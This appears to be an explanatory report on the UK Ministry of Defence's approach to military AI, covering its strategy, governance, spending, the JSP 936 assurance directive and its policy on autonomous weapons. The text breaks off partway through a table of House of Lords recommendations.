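# The UK Ministry of Defence and its approach to military AI

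## What does the Ministry want from AI, and who runs the work?

The Ministry of Defence is the British government department that directs and pays for the Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force. It works through component organisations, such as the Army or the agency that buys equipment, each with its own leaders and budget. In June 2022 the Ministry published a strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) and a policy statement committing it to five ethical principles. Since then the war in Ukraine and a full defence review have made AI a much larger part of British military planning, and the Ministry has promised a new approach to AI.

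The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) defines AI broadly, as a family of general-purpose technologies that enable machines to do tasks normally requiring human or other biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data how to do them. The Ministry's own examples include software for managing careers and software for hunting sea mines, which the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) lists alongside object detection and the analysis of radio signals. The strategy also contains a scale of autonomy, from equipment that a person operates throughout to "highly autonomous" systems that make independent decisions within goals that people have defined.

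### The 2022 strategy

The Ministry's vision is to be, in AI, "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". Officials use "effective" to cover winning battles and working well with allies, and "efficient" to cover productivity. They say the Ministry wants to be trusted by the public, its partners and its own staff, and to influence how the rest of the world develops the technology. The words "for our size" look like a concession that the UK will not match the United States or China. They also make the vision hard to test, because there is no agreed way to rank mid-sized defence ministries by how much people trust them.

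Four objectives sit under the vision:

- **Become "AI ready".** This is mostly about people and data. The Ministry undertook to train its leaders, recruit specialists, create career paths for them, and treat data as a strategic asset. It also promised a "digital backbone", meaning the shared networks and computing on which AI depends.
- **Adopt AI at pace and scale.** The strategy separates "AI Now", mature techniques that the Ministry can roll out at once, from "AI Next", research at the cutting edge.
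- **Strengthen the UK's defence AI industry and research.** The promised measures include clearer signals to companies about what the Ministry will buy, easier access to defence data, and fewer obstacles for small firms.
- **Shape AI developments abroad.** Here the Ministry wanted to influence international norms, limit the spread of harmful technology and reduce the risk of miscalculation between states. It also undertook to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI in its strategic systems.

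### An arrangement without an owner

The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", and this was deliberate. If AI can help with payroll, radar and logistics, the people who run each of those are best placed to decide where it fits. So each part of the Ministry pursues the kinds of AI most relevant to it, while head office sets policy and targets and directs the strategically important programmes. Strategic Command, which then managed capabilities shared by all three services, was responsible for making the results work together in operations.

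Two small central bodies coordinate this work. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a head office team, writes the policy frameworks for developing and using AI. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which started work in the summer of 2022, is the focal point for research, development and technical questions. *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, by the trade body techUK, described it as a hub to champion and enable the technology across the armed forces. The 2022 policy statement makes one senior civil servant, the second permanent secretary, personally answerable for AI policy and ethics across the Ministry, which is a narrower responsibility than being in charge of the programmes.

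The science comes largely from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry's research arm. In July 2022 it set up a research centre with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, with funding from the Ministry's chief scientific adviser. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) lists research topics including training machines without vast amounts of data, applying AI to war games, handling many sensors at once, ethics, and finding the limits of AI models. The centre started small, with Dstl expecting it to create at least five to eight academic posts.

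With the work spread this way, no one may be able to answer a question about the whole. In November 2026, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom of information request had established that the Ministry keeps no central record of where staff use AI in writing policy documents, and that it leaves individuals to verify the output. This case concerns office work, not weapons, but policy documents are the responsibility of head office, which is supposed to keep the rest of the Ministry coherent.

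### What Parliament found

The Defence Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Ministry, produced the first long outside assessment of the strategy's progress. A sub-committee began the inquiry, took 22 written submissions and questioned academics, companies, a minister and senior officials in February and March 2024. The general election that July interrupted the inquiry, and a new committee completed it and published the report in January 2025.

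Much of the evidence was about industry, and it was mixed. Government research had counted 3,713 AI companies in the UK in 2023, but nobody knew how many worked on defence. KBR and Frazer-Nash Consultancy put the military AI sector at roughly £285 million in 2023 and projected £1.2 billion by 2028. Simona Soare of Lancaster University told MPs that the UK was estimated to invest twice as much in defence AI as France or Germany. She also said that 75 to 80 per cent of companies in the field were small enterprises or start-ups, and that fewer than one start-up in five lasted four years. That makes the industry a weak supplier base for an armed force that may need its software maintained for decades. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, said there were good people "within a slightly fragmented system".

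The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the Ministry's policy documents recognised the change under way, but that "there is a gap between the department's rhetoric and the reality". The MPs wrote that people in defence still too often treated AI as a novelty. Their criticism concerned the aim of becoming "AI ready" more than any piece of equipment, so they recommended better data and digital infrastructure, more AI in military education, easier movement of specialists between civilian and defence jobs, quicker security clearance, and simpler procurement. They left the ethics of autonomous weapons to a House of Lords committee that had already reported on the subject.

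The Ministry has since changed at least its buying procedures. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a three-month route, opened in April 2026, for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf products. It compares this with an earlier average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of those large contracts were for hardware that no one could buy in three months, and the new figure is a target for a route only months old.

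### From the Strategic Defence Review to a promised new approach

The government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 set a ten-year direction for the armed forces and gave AI and autonomy higher priority. According to a UK government announcement, the Review called for the forces to rely more on autonomy immediately and to bring large numbers of uncrewed systems into service within five years. Under the resulting model, as the House of Lords Library summarises it, all three services operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment. The Review also called for a Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect the forces' sensors to their weapons, and for the Ministry to automate at least 20 per cent of its human resources, finance and commercial work by July 2028.

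A year later, the Defence Secretary and the four most senior officials and officers wrote to everyone in defence. Their letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), is dated 10 June 2026. They argue that the UK must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage, and that staff must move from "scepticism and occasional use" to using it in daily work. To speed up adoption at the front line, they created the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, to work on four problems: fusing intelligence from many sources, understanding the electromagnetic environment when an enemy is jamming signals, automating parts of military planning, and controlling swarms of uncrewed systems.

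The letter comes with a list of actions. Every major exercise is to include AI, line managers are to set AI objectives for civil servants, and the Ministry is to develop its legal and ethical framework. The Ministry also aims to offer staff the most capable commercial models at every level of secrecy, with the US government helping it get access to American ones. The signatories promised "specific, measurable lines of effort", but the list gives few ways to measure progress. Many items begin with "aim to", "look to" or "encourage", and only one has a deadline, the wish that all personnel take up AI training within a year.

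The structure around these plans has changed too, though there is still no single person or body in charge of AI. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which followed on 30 June 2026, describes merging seventeen organisations into four "Areas". Their heads, who signed the letter alongside the minister, are the permanent secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Chief of Defence Nuclear and the National Armaments Director, who oversees buying and industry. Taskforce RAID reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Dstl and a new innovation agency now come under the Armaments Director. The Ministry intends to develop the DAIC as its "enduring centre for AI delivery", which suggests a more practical job than the hub of 2022. A separate digital function is to keep data and AI work consistent across defence. Neither the letter nor the AI chapter of the Plan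 mentions the DAU.

Both documents promise a "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with each Area to write its own action plan in response. The Ministry appears not to have published the Approach by early December 2026. Until it does, the 2022 strategy remains the latest complete statement of what the Ministry wants from AI, though the letter of June 2026, which never mentions that strategy, is a better guide to current priorities. Political turnover may have slowed the work. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts that John Healey, the Defence Secretary who signed the letter, resigned over the summer. Dan Jarvis succeeded him, Wes Streeting soon succeeded Jarvis, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

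### The money

*The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) covers £298 billion of spending over the financial years 2026/27 to 2029/30. The amount for AI depends on which spending is counted, and the Plan contains several figures.

| What the figure covers | Four-year total |
|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | £100m |
| Project FRONTIER (decision-support software) and other enablers | £100m |
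| AI to help land commanders decide | £80m |
| AI for sifting underwater surveillance data | £20m |
| Project ASGARD, the Army's targeting system | £370m |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8bn |
| "AI and autonomy" in the table of novel technology | about £3.6bn |
| Autonomous systems of all kinds | over £5bn |

The first four rows are the only ones that the Ministry lists specifically as AI investments. They total £300 million, about 0.1 per cent of the overall sum. The list has no line for the DAIC, so the Plan does not show what the centre costs. The £5 billion for autonomous systems includes much that is not AI, such as £1.1 billion for mine-hunting equipment, £310 million for a centre that sets standards for uncrewed systems, and at least £1.3 billion for a naval fleet in which one class of ship will have a crew. The "AI and autonomy" row lies somewhere between the two and is perhaps most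 useful for showing the trend, a rise from £380 million in the first year to £1.3 billion in the last. But a separate row covers "uncrewed systems", and the Plan does not explain where one category ends and the other begins.

These rows overlap, so they cannot sensibly be added up, and this is why accounts of British military AI spending differ so much. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, lists £5 billion for drones and then "over £5bn for military AI systems" as a further item. The Plan has only one sum of that size, and it is for autonomous systems. The Ministry argues that it spends well beyond the named AI projects because AI is also part of larger programmes. This is probably true, and it makes an exact total impossible to check from outside. The Ministry also describes all the figures as indicative and reserves the right to defer or cancel any programme.

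The number of users may be a better measure of the Ministry of Defence's progress towards becoming "AI ready" than its budget. The Ministry reports that at least 20,000 people have AI tools within its office systems, and that trials are under way of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

### Ukrainian data

Funding alone does not provide the data that military AI needs. A model that recognises tanks has to learn from pictures of tanks, ideally including some that are camouflaged, obscured by smoke or taken with a poor camera, and an army at peace has few of these. On 24 August 2026, on his first trip abroad as prime minister, Burnham signed an agreement in Kyiv that makes the UK the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian defence platform.

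*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a collection of millions of images and other data from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. British companies and researchers may use it to train and test models. Ukraine's defence ministry has stated that systems trained on this material analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. That rate is impressive for a real war, but a British buyer would also want to know how often the systems mistake something else for a target, which the figure does not show.

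In return, the UK offers Ukraine the support of its AI industry and its research and development (Cole and Wilkinson, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, 2026). CNA's *UK, Ukraine sign AI defence partnership linked to battlefield technology* (2026) lists battlefield sensors and low-power chips for drones among the joint projects. The two governments signed a *Joint Declaration of Intent* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a form that states ordinarily use for political rather than binding commitments. Practical access still seems to have followed quickly. By late September, Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) had reported the platform's opening to British firms.

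### One system at work: ASGARD

Project ASGARD is the Army's attempt to shorten the time between spotting a target and hitting it, and the nearest thing the Ministry has to a showpiece for AI on land. The Army calls the method "recce-strike", short for reconnaissance and strike. It works in three steps:

1. Drones, vehicles and other sources, including satellites and cyber intelligence, find a possible target.
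2. A digital network carries the data to the "deciders", with AI software to help them reach a decision faster. The UK's position on autonomous weapons governs how much of that decision a person must make.
3. The order goes to whichever weapon suits the case, such as artillery, a long-range missile, an aircraft or a single-use drone.

Many of the parts already existed, and ASGARD connects them. The Digital Targeting Web is meant to do the same across all the services, but it is at an earlier stage. The Ministry planned a first basic version of the secret cloud computing that supports it for late 2026, and expects the full web to reach full capability only between 2030 and 2035.

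British soldiers tried elements of ASGARD in Estonia in May 2025 during Exercise Spring Storm, a NATO exercise. The British force stationed in Estonia now uses the system. The Ministry of Defence spent £100 million on it in the two years before the Plan and says it has reduced the time that troops there need to detect, decide and strike. The Plan does not quantify the reduction or report how accurately the system identifies targets. The goal of making the Army "ten times more lethal" applies to the whole force, including tanks and missiles, and is not a test result for ASGARD.

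In an earlier trial at the same annual exercise, in May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning program that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The Ministry of Defence reported a "significant reduction" in planning time compared with a human team, with results of equal or higher quality. Its account of the trial in the strategy also does not include the number of hours saved or how quality was judged.

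Small British firms are supplying newer systems to units. On 2 December 2026 the government announced a £3.1 million contract for Arondite, which has 80 staff, to support Taskforce RAID. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use its Cobalt platform to coordinate missions, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The new work should let them replace one supplier's AI model with another's without rebuilding the underlying systems.

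## What must an AI project pass before the armed forces may use it?

An AI project in British defence must pass checks set by two UK Ministry of Defence documents, as well as the usual safety, security and legal reviews for military equipment. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy statement that accompanied the ministry's AI strategy, contains five ethical principles. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called Joint Service Publication 936 or JSP 936, turns those principles into compulsory steps.

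Apart from ruling out weapons that lack proper human involvement, neither document lists which systems are allowed. The Ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than on what the job is. Officials accept that some ideas may be impossible to deliver responsibly, but think it "much more likely" that a team can find an acceptable way, so the checks serve more to change projects than to forbid them.

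### The five principles

The principles apply to everything from office software to weapons, and from a system's first design to its disposal.

- Human-centricity requires a team to assess a system's effects on people, good and bad. Those people include the Ministry's own staff, civilians and the targets of military action.
- Responsibility requires identified people to answer for each part of a system and for its results, with a clear account of how humans control it. Nobody may deploy a system without this.
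- Understanding requires those who use or oversee a system to know enough about it for their role, including when it is likely to fail. Some machine-learning systems are hard to explain, so the Ministry accepts an audit of their outputs instead.
- Bias and harm mitigation requires those in charge to look for unintended harm, such as discrimination learned from skewed data, and to reduce it. The duty continues if the system changes or moves to a new use.
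- Reliability requires evidence that a system performs within set limits, copes with unexpected inputs and resists attack.

Few people would object to any of these principles, but they are difficult to apply when they conflict. For example, a model that is easier to understand may be less accurate. JSP 936 says that teams will "almost always" have to balance one principle against another, and that they must also consider military need.

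The Ministry wrote the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. The two organisations held interviews and workshops, and tested the principles on hypothetical military uses of AI. An AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the Ministry set up in 2021, commented on the drafts and on ways to apply them.

The panel is an informal board that advises the second permanent secretary and has no formal power to decide anything. The UK Ministry of Defence appointed its members. In June 2022 five of the fifteen, including the chair, were Ministry officials or officers. The others came mostly from universities and industry, with one from Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. The panel had no part in the policies on autonomous weapons or AI safety. It had met three times by June 2022 and ten times by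 October 2025, according to the Ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first report on how the principles work in practice. Meeting about once every six months gives the panel enough time to discuss policy and some real cases, but not to examine each project.

### What JSP 936 covers

The directive separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do, which is only recommended. It covers AI that the Ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need. Examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, learning algorithms in command systems, tools that suggest plans to commanders, and language models in human resources. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2025, *Defence*) told Parliament in a written answer that AI from outside suppliers has to meet the same standards as AI made within the Ministry.

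The directive does not cover public search engines or predictive text on phones. It also exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, but only where the risk from the material they produce is low. Copilot could therefore be exempt when used to tidy up meeting notes but not when used to draft something with serious consequences.

Older systems should comply with the directive as far as possible. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt the rules if it assesses and manages the extra risk. A cover note describes much of the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist in November 2024. The steps that teams "must" take are therefore less strict than they sound.

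### From assessment to approval

A team must seek legal advice at the start and identify its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), the senior leader accountable for how that organisation governs AI. It must also carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start and repeat it whenever a material change alters the risk. The resulting rating combines the severity of a potential harm with its likelihood, and determines who approves the project.

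| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The component organisation, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary or, by exception, ministers |

Even a cheap project can reach the top of this table, because the UK Ministry of Defence also applies it to programmes that fall below the usual thresholds for senior approval. The rating measures what the Ministry calls residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place and working as intended.

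Outsiders know the names of the five ratings but not the thresholds between them. The method for assigning them is in the second part of JSP 936, which contains an ethical risk assessment toolkit. *Supporting Resources*, an undated web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the Ministry's research laboratory, lists the toolkit as unavailable to the general public, though this may change. The published part requires the leaders of "medium or high risk" projects to inform the RAISO, but neither term is one of the five ratings.

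Teams must refer two kinds of AI to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership": AI in "kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, and AI in novel or contentious applications. On a strict reading, a weapon project with a low enough rating would not need referral. The wording also allows a broader reading, which the Ministry may intend.

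### Testing, halting and reporting

Even after a project is approved, the team must test the system. It has to define the conditions the system is meant to work in, such as the terrain, weather and type of sensor, and show that the system performs across all of them, including at their limits. It must also show that the system behaves safely when conditions go beyond those limits. Teams that use machine learning keep separate data for training the model, for testing it during development and for a final check by a separate group. After that, people must monitor the system and its surroundings for as long as it is in use.

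AI assurance turns such results into a reasoned case for trusting the system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides such a case into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The argument is easy to neglect, but it is needed because a test result supports a claim about a system in the field only as far as the test resembled the field. For example, a thousand trials in clear weather do little to show how a camera will perform in smoke.

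If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, the UK Ministry of Defence requires those responsible to halt its development or deployment safely until they can manage the risks. This applies when severe harm is happening, significant harm is imminent or there is a risk of catastrophe. A system in service that behaves outside acceptable bounds must also be withdrawn until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

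Each component organisation's board must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit. The directive does not require the Ministry to publish these statements.

### Two invented projects

The following projects are illustrations, not descriptions of real systems. They have no ratings, because the criteria for those are not public.

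Suppose the Army wants a chatbot to answer soldiers' questions about pay, leave and postings. This is a language model in human resources, so JSP 936 applies. The legal advice would probably focus on employment law and personal data. In the ethical assessment, the team lists who is affected, including soldiers, their families and personnel staff, and considers what could go wrong. A wrong answer about an allowance could cost a family money, and the model might serve some groups worse than others.

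The team then adds controls that limit the chatbot to official regulations, make it show which rule it has used, send difficult cases to a person, and give soldiers a clear way to challenge an answer. The chatbot must also identify itself as AI. If the remaining risk is minor or moderate, the Army can approve the project itself. When the pay rules change and the team retrains the model, it has to test the old answers as well as the new ones.

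Suppose the Army also wants software to mark possible military vehicles in drone video. An analyst looks at each mark and decides whether to report it. The directive applies too, since object recognition is its first example. The people affected now include the analyst, commanders who rely on the reports, anyone in the vehicles and civilians nearby. The team needs pictures of civilian lorries parked beside army ones, and of decoys, smoke and damaged vehicles. It must collect or set aside some of this material for the final check. If the Army later uses the software in a different region, the team must re-examine whether the original evidence still applies and who is in control.

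It is debatable whether this aid counts as "AI in kinetic effects", a phrase JSP 936 does not define. The aid fires nothing, but its marks could be the first step towards a strike if it feeds a network such as the Army's ASGARD. A cautious team would ask the DAU early. A severe or critical rating would send the decision to the second permanent secretary.

### The weakness in rating residual risk

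Many of the controls do not exist yet when a project starts, so the first rating is partly a forecast and depends on how confident the team is in its own plans.

The main control on the target-recognition aid is the analyst, who must confirm each mark before anyone acts on it. If the team assumes that this check works, it will judge that a false mark is unlikely to lead to a wrong strike, and may rate the risk low enough for the Army to approve the aid by itself. But an analyst with hundreds of marks to confirm and very little time may start to accept most of them. The control would then be weaker than the team assumed, and the real risk higher. Because of the low rating, the project would not have needed approval from senior officials outside the Army, who might have questioned the assumption.

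There are still good reasons to measure residual risk. A rating that ignored controls would send many weapon-related projects to the top of the Ministry and give teams no credit for making their systems safer. As safeguards, the directive requires senior leaders to keep evidence for their decisions and take advice from qualified people. It also recommends an independent ethics check for large projects and those with significant ethical risk, but a team that has underestimated the risk may decide that it does not need the check.

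Civil government has a similar problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) examines the government's AI risk management toolkit for the public sector, published in September 2026. Some of the toolkit's controls work only if they are sufficiently independent, but it does not specify how independent they must be. The paper proposes recording three numbers beside each control, which it argues "makes the residual-risk score mean what it says". The Ministry could add something like this to JSP 936 without changing its approval levels.

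### How the rules work in practice

By October 2025, seventeen organisations had each nominated a RAISO. They ranged from the Army and the Royal Navy to the UK Hydrographic Office and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. RAISOs make sure that their organisation has the people and procedures to test and certify systems, but do not do this work themselves. They also prepare the annual assurance statements.

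Based on the first set of statements, the UK Ministry of Defence described its progress as at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Up to eight had not, though a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The biggest problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. In some organisations, technical experts supported the RAISO on top of their main jobs. The shortage matters for the approval system because someone has to know enough to challenge a project team's view of its own controls.

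The Ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This is difficult to check because the report does not give the number of projects assessed, their ratings or the number of systems halted, and each organisation reported on itself.

Outside assessors could make up for some of the missing staff. But *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, by research centres at the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, identifies obstacles to both the supply of outside assessment and the demand for it.

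In 2026 the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) published more practical guidance, its AI Practitioner's Handbook. *AI and Defence*, by the solicitor Tom Whittaker, describes the handbook's templates for "model cards", which briefly record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for "system cards", which cover the larger system around it. The handbook also sets out what evidence a team needs at each stage and when to escalate a problem. It treats assurance as a cycle that continues after deployment. The part on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote, so teams had better instructions for documenting a model than for judging whether its use was right.

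The DAIC's AI Model Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Even if a model does well in a shared test, the project team still has to analyse how the test environment differs from the real one. CSIS found that JSP 936's duty to monitor a system's performance in service does not yet carry through into contracts.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow looked for such problems in the directive itself, JSP 936, and sorted the difficulties of applying it into eight areas. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, how people and AI interact, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary. Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a sound foundation that needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Because they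 reviewed its requirements rather than following projects, their work is better evidence of where teams are likely to struggle than of how often they do. Their findings are consistent with what the RAISOs reported about staff and guidance.

### AI in policy documents

JSP 936 requires documents and images made with the help of AI to carry a clear statement that AI was used. The Ministry has followed this rule in its own publications. The directive's foreword has a note that people and AI wrote it together, and the RAISO report ends with a note that AI helped with spelling and summaries.

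Head office can know little about the rest because, as Thomas reported, the Ministry keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves staff to check the output. This alone does not break the directive, which requires a label on the document, not a central register. If the AI was an ordinary office tool and the document carried little risk, the directive does not apply, and the user is responsible for checking the output anyway.

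Policy documents vary widely in risk. The same software can draft a note about car parking, which is surely low risk, and a much riskier paper on how to choose targets. Without a central record, the Ministry would struggle to find out whether staff judge the risk correctly and remember to apply the label.

### Do the rules slow adoption or speed it up?

Action on Armed Violence, a British organisation that monitors the harm done by explosive weapons, considers the safeguards too weak. Overton (2026) argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and poor safeguards put human control in doubt as the armed forces adopt AI faster. The charge of secrecy has some support, since the toolkit is unpublished and a RAISO report gives no figures, although the Ministry did publish the main directive, removing only its references to internal policies. The written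 rules on contractors are strict, but the Ministry itself reports that suppliers vary in capability and that organisations urgently need more consistent contract terms.

Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, also criticises the Ministry for failing to record civilian harm after attacks. If he is right, this weakens the ethical risk assessment too. A team has to estimate how likely its system is to hurt civilians, and nobody can check the accuracy of those estimates without records of actual harm.

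The Ministry argues that clear ethics rules speed up adoption, in response to the worry that they hold projects back. Teams that know the requirements can deal with problems early, and commanders are more willing to use a system when they can see the evidence for it. The Ministry reports that JSP 936 has given project teams more confidence and helped companies understand what the Ministry expects of them. This is plausible, particularly for small firms that are new to defence. However, the Ministry has not published a comparison of how long projects took before and after the directive, and the Army warned in its contribution that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

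The rules may soon change. The Ministry of Defence promised in its leadership letter of June 2026 to develop its legal and ethical framework. It also plans to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". That could relieve the shortage of qualified staff, though a quick evaluation would not show how the target-recognition aid performs in a particular place. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, two years after publication. There was no sign of a newer version by early December, and the published text still assigns duties to organisations that predate the Ministry's reorganisation into four Areas.

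## Which autonomous weapons does the UK accept, and which does it rule out?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without a further human decision, though states disagree on the exact definition. The UK accepts some of these weapons but rules out any that lack "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits in advance, so which weapons the UK accepts depends largely on how tight those limits have to be.

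### The position in Annex C

In Annex C of its 2022 policy, which covers lethal autonomous weapons, the UK Ministry of Defence states that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The UK also opposes building or using any weapon that lacks meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement from design to disposal, because such weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The Ministry summarises that law as four principles: distinction between military targets and civilians, necessity, humanity, and proportionality, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain.

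The annex does not define "fully autonomous". In context, the term seems to mean a weapon that lacks the required human involvement, not any weapon that picks its own targets. This makes the pledge partly circular, since the UK promises not to build weapons with too little human involvement but decides for itself how much is enough. The pledge still excludes some weapons, because a commander could hardly use a weapon under this policy if nobody could foresee or limit what it would attack. But the Ministry explicitly keeps open the option of using AI in weapons.

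The Ministry explained its terms more fully in February 2024, when it answered a House of Lords inquiry in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024). It aims to achieve meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement, which occurs whenever authorised and qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit a system. This includes testing and training before use, setting the system's limits and monitoring it during use, and investigations and updates afterwards. The right mixture depends on factors such as the purpose, the surroundings and the threat. For example, the Ministry says a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a complex urban area.

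*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law, called for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". The Ministry now uses the same phrase but spreads the control over a weapon's whole life, so good decisions by designers, testers and commanders can add up to control even when nobody decides on a particular attack.

### A ship under missile attack

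The Ministry illustrates its approach with a ship facing hypersonic weapons, which may need defences that detect a missile and open fire faster than a person could react. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or over about 1.7 kilometres per second. If the ship's radar first detected one at an illustrative distance of 30 kilometres, the crew would have at most about 18 seconds, and the defensive missile would need part of that time to reach its target. An officer who had to approve each shot might well do so too late.

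People can still control the system, but mostly before the missile appears. Engineers decide which combinations of speed, height and course count as an attack. Testers check that the system does not confuse a missile with an airliner. The captain decides when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers and when to switch it off. After an engagement, investigators can examine what the system fired at and why.

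This case is persuasive because the limits provide most of the control that a human decision would otherwise provide. Few objects at sea behave like a hypersonic missile, the automatic mode need not stay on for long, and the crew has a fair idea of what else is nearby. It is also an easy case, since the target has nobody in it and the alternative may be losing the ship. It is not especially futuristic either. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the Lords inquiry, Tom Watts, a researcher who has studied automation in air defence, urged the UK to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous and automated functions are already in widespread use.

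### A drone searching a wide area

Suppose the Army has a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and is allowed to attack any it recognises without a person's approval. The drone and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for an armoured one. On a 20-minute flight over five square kilometres of open ground that most civilians have left, it might scan ten civilian vehicles, which works out on average to one mistake every hundred flights. On an eight-hour flight over 400 square kilometres with villages and a main road, it might scan 3,000 and make three mistakes on average in a single flight. The software is equally accurate on both flights, but the second exposes far more people to its errors.

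The commander's judgement also becomes more out of date the longer the drone flies. A road that was empty at launch could have a line of refugees on it by the sixth hour. This is a particular problem for proportionality, because the commander has to weigh the likely harm to civilians without knowing where or when the drone will strike.

Some targets can be much harder for the software to identify than others. Few civilian vehicles look like a tank, but a pick-up truck carrying soldiers may look just like one carrying farm workers. If the drone is allowed to attack people, the software would also have to recognise soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, because the law protects them.

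The short flight looks fairly close to the ship case, and the long one does not. But the 2022 policy has no maximum area or flight time, no acceptable error rate and no list of permitted targets, and it does not require a commander to be able to call the weapon back. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that limits imposed early in development would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". That concern has some merit, since eight hours over an empty sea is very different from eight hours over a town. Without such limits, though, nobody outside the Ministry can tell from the policy whether the long flight would be allowed. Officials would decide case by case, and how senior they must be would depend on the project's ethical risk rating.

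Some campaigners would base the rule on the type of target. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made a submission asking the government to oppose all weapons that can target people autonomously. That rule would allow the ship's defences against missiles and exclude a drone that targets soldiers on its own. It is clearer than the Ministry's test, though someone would still have to decide whether attacking a crewed tank counts as targeting people.

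### The legal review of new weapons

Every new British weapon must also pass a legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

British reviewers also consider whether the weapon can work properly for its intended purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence describes legal review as a repeated process, not a single "review and release" event, and accepts that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon. It does not specify how large the change must be. This matters most for a system that keeps learning in service, because many small updates could add up to behaviour very different from what the lawyers examined. The Ministry acknowledges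 the problem and says its reviews will need to adapt.

Even a good legal review cannot cover every way a weapon might be used. Lawyers might reasonably clear the hypothetical drone for attacking tanks in open country, but a commander could then send it over a town. Targeting procedures and rules of engagement have to govern the commander's decision, and the Ministry treats the review as only one of its controls.

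### The House of Lords inquiry

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The committee had heard "significant concerns" about whether weapons that use AI for targeting could comply with humanitarian law. It also found that real-world data for training them is limited in quantity and quality, and that commercial drones and open-source software could help armed groups build their own. The Ministry claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had not yet found this to be true.

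The Conservative government replied in February 2024. It agreed with much of the report but rejected the recommendations that would have restricted it most.

| What the committee recommended | How the government replied |
|---|---|
| Adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused "at this time" |
| Build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon | Agreed, through context-appropriate involvement |
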